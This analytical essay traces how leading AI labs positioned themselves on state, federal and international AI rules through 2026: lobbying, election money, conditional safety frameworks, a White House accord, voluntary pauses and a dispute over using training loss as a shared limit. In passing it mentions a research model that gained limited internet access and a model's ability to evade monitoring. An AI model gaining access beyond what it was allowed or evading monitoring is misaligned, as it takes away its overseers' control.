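| Lab | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) | RAISE Act (law 2025) | EU code of practice (2025) | Federal attempts to block state AI laws |
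|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Endorsed | Voiced concerns, then welcomed the signed version | Signed | Opposed the 2025 ban; its own 2026 draft would have overridden some state laws |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked to count as compliant if it followed EU or federal rules | Welcomed the signed version | Signed | Asked for a federal override in 2025 and 2026 |
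| Google | Opposed | No clear public position | No clear public position | Signed, with a warning | Backed the 2025 ban through lobbyists |
| Meta | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Opposed through an industry alliance | Refused | Backed the 2025 ban through lobbyists |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No clear public position | No clear public position | Signed only the safety chapter | No clear public position; sued California over a separate law on training data |

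The labs split over the bill that would have cost them the most to comply with and came closer together on the less costly ones. Anthropic was the most favourable to state laws, but it too warmed to the RAISE Act only after the governor had softened it. A general stance on regulation was also a poor guide to positions on particular measures. Musk backed the strictest bill in the table, but a year later xAI signed only part of a code that OpenAI and Google had signed in full.

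A 2025 proposal in Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei attacked it in The New York Times, while the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The idea returned in 2026, when the administration proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own plan in the same week that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft Great American AI Act and Altman met congressional leaders.

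Industry pressure also shortened the government's own review of new models. A draft executive order in May 2026 gave officials 90 days to review a frontier model, but the version Trump signed allowed 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the delay in signing to industry objections and names David Sacks among the objectors. It is unclear which labs, if any, joined him.

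### Money in the 2026 elections

The labs' leaders also funded opposing sides in the congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single light national rule to replace state laws, started in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million that year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife Anna gave $25 million and promised another $25 million. Brockman gave personally, not on OpenAI's behalf. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups, which worked mainly on state elections.

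In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was about a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025. These sums predate most of the campaign, so the final totals will be higher.

The two sides spent money against each other in a Manhattan race for the House, in which Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was a candidate. By February Leading the Future had spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him, and a group tied to Public First Action was spending $450,000 in his favour. Brockman's money was therefore helping to fight the sponsor of a law that OpenAI had welcomed two months earlier. Brockman could reply that he objects to state laws and not to regulation, and the essay he wrote with Altman in November does call for shared limits. But a legislator who watched that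 race would learn that sponsors of rules on the labs can face well-funded opposition, even when some of the labs say they support the rules.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included outside testing, public reports on their models and protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

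Disclosure is an imperfect measure of conduct, especially for security, since a company may keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping thieves. It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. It explained that the first release had been experimental, and nobody could fine it for the delay.

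Amodei believes labs can improve one another without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. The spread of safety frameworks is consistent with this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

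The labs later made parts of the same frameworks conditional on what their rivals did. From October 2024 Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other lab. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training if it could not make a model safe in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that such a promise made little sense if competitors kept going.

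A clause like this can discourage cheating, because a lab that cuts corners loses its advantage once the others follow. But it is easy to trigger when there are several labs. Suppose a lab may relax its safeguards when any one of four rivals falls short, and each rival has a 10 percent chance of falling short in a year. The chance that at least one does is 34 percent in the first year and 57 percent within two. The labs also cannot see most of each other's safeguards, so one might relax its own because it wrongly suspects a rival.

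### From the September essay to the Paris Call

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. It proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. VandeHei and Allen give a more careful account, in which Altman agreed but Hassabis and Musk backed only the direction of the essay.

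The agreement required little of the labs at the time. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, and that the proposals relied on all of them acting together and to some extent on the government. Anthropic, however, committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for the other labs.

President Trump, who opposed new rules, invited the companies to the White House on 29 September. Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Microsoft was not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

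1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and models should not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

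The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he expected the companies to police each other. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) adds that he planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the work, and that the companies already did, or had already promised, some of what they signed. The accord leaves open whether Congress should later make the steps law.

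The accord includes outside auditors from the start, so in one respect it is stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care, which relied on self-grading for its first 16 years. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and a rival that suspects cheating has no right to see the report. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord's signatories disagreed about what it meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A lab could sincerely sign it either as a first draft of a law or as a reason not to have one, so the signatures are weak evidence of a common purpose.

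Six weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November. Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. Google and Meta had joined their own government's voluntary accord but not this international one, which was also voluntary, while Microsoft had joined only the international one. The Call's promises were so mild that cost is an unlikely reason for Google and Meta to have stayed out.

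### Pauses that nobody joined

Some labs did slow down alone. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

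The pause was a limited sacrifice. OpenAI could still sell what it already had, and on 29 September, with training still halted, it launched a range of products, including a new personal assistant. Eleven days is also only about an eighth of a three-month lead. Altman made a larger sacrifice when he postponed the company's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

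Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was longer and did not follow an accident. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic gave up more than its revised February policy required, so the clauses do not fully predict what a lab will do.

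No competitor had publicly matched Anthropic's delay by early December. OpenAI published its proposal for limits within hours, but the proposal committed it to nothing until other labs agreed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. An industry-wide delay would presumably have achieved more, which is the labs' own argument for a binding rule.

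### The dispute over a yardstick

A joint limit needs a measure that everyone accepts. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity and published the company's scores. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity measures how uncertain they are about the next one. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means a better model.

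The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses the usual natural logarithm, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected further major capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that labs agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a specified milestone.

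OpenAI made a concession by publishing the scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Anthropic responded on 4 December by releasing its own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It offered to work on shared measures but argued against relying on loss to set a limit.

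Kaplan's main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture what the model gains later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

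凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises Kaplan's other two objections. A lab could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. A limit on pretraining would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

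Losses are also hard to compare across labs because each lab calculates its loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage. One lab divides the passage into 100 tokens and reports a loss of 0.90, while the other divides it into 130 and reports 0.69. Only the second would appear to have reached the 0.70 mark. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but the labs would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, which an outside evaluator could keep secret.

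Anthropic had a commercial reason to object, since a careless comparison would stop its models first. But Kaplan's strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own models and does not depend on how Anthropic counts tokens. The two labs' positions were also closer than the dispute suggests, because Pachocki had proposed basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Neither company had said where the first limit should be. Constantin notes that OpenAI's essay of 30 November also named no body to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the limit, whereas Kaplan wanted outside evaluators. Denmark's dairies had an easier task with their limit of 16 percent water in butter, because any inspector could test any dairy's butter the same way.

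### A small group with a lot at stake

The labs have one clear advantage over most earlier coalitions: there are very few of them. Five of the six companies that signed the September accord compete to train the most capable models, compared with 26 utilities in the nuclear operators' institute and more than 1,300 Danish dairies. The labs' leaders can agree on a common position in an afternoon, as they did on 12 September.

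The AI companies differ more than the dairies did, however. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to their models, while Google and Meta have large advertising businesses and could more easily afford a long delay. Meta has also released many of its models for anyone to download, and a rule that holds developers responsible for later misuse threatens that approach most. Nvidia sells chips to all of them, so a general slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Any one rule would cost some of these companies more than others, and nobody has yet proposed compensating those that would lose most.

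Producers outside the group also weaken it. Chinese developers did not sign the accord, or the EU code when it launched, and many of them release models that anyone can download. They could expand while American labs held back, as China's vitamin producers did while the price cartel held back, and an American law would not bind them.

The hardest condition to meet may be that the prize for being first is small. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Even OpenAI's case for shared limits begins by praising competition, which OpenAI says drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. A firm that leaves a butter scheme may gain a few customers, whereas a lab that breaks an agreed slowdown might hope to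 win most of the market.

This record is short. The September agreement was 12 weeks old in early December, and the Danish dairies did not fall out with their ministry until seven years after they first asked for a law. Some strains had already appeared, including the campaign money, the different signatories in Washington and Paris, and the argument over the yardstick. But no leading lab had publicly withdrawn its support for a slower pace, and two had given up some time or information without being legally required to.

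Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law that would force the labs to choose between their principles and lower costs. ABC News reported that lawmakers did little with a Senate group's 2024 recommendations, and that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed. Europe's code of practice came closest to forcing that choice, and the labs split over it a year before any of them publicly called for a slowdown.
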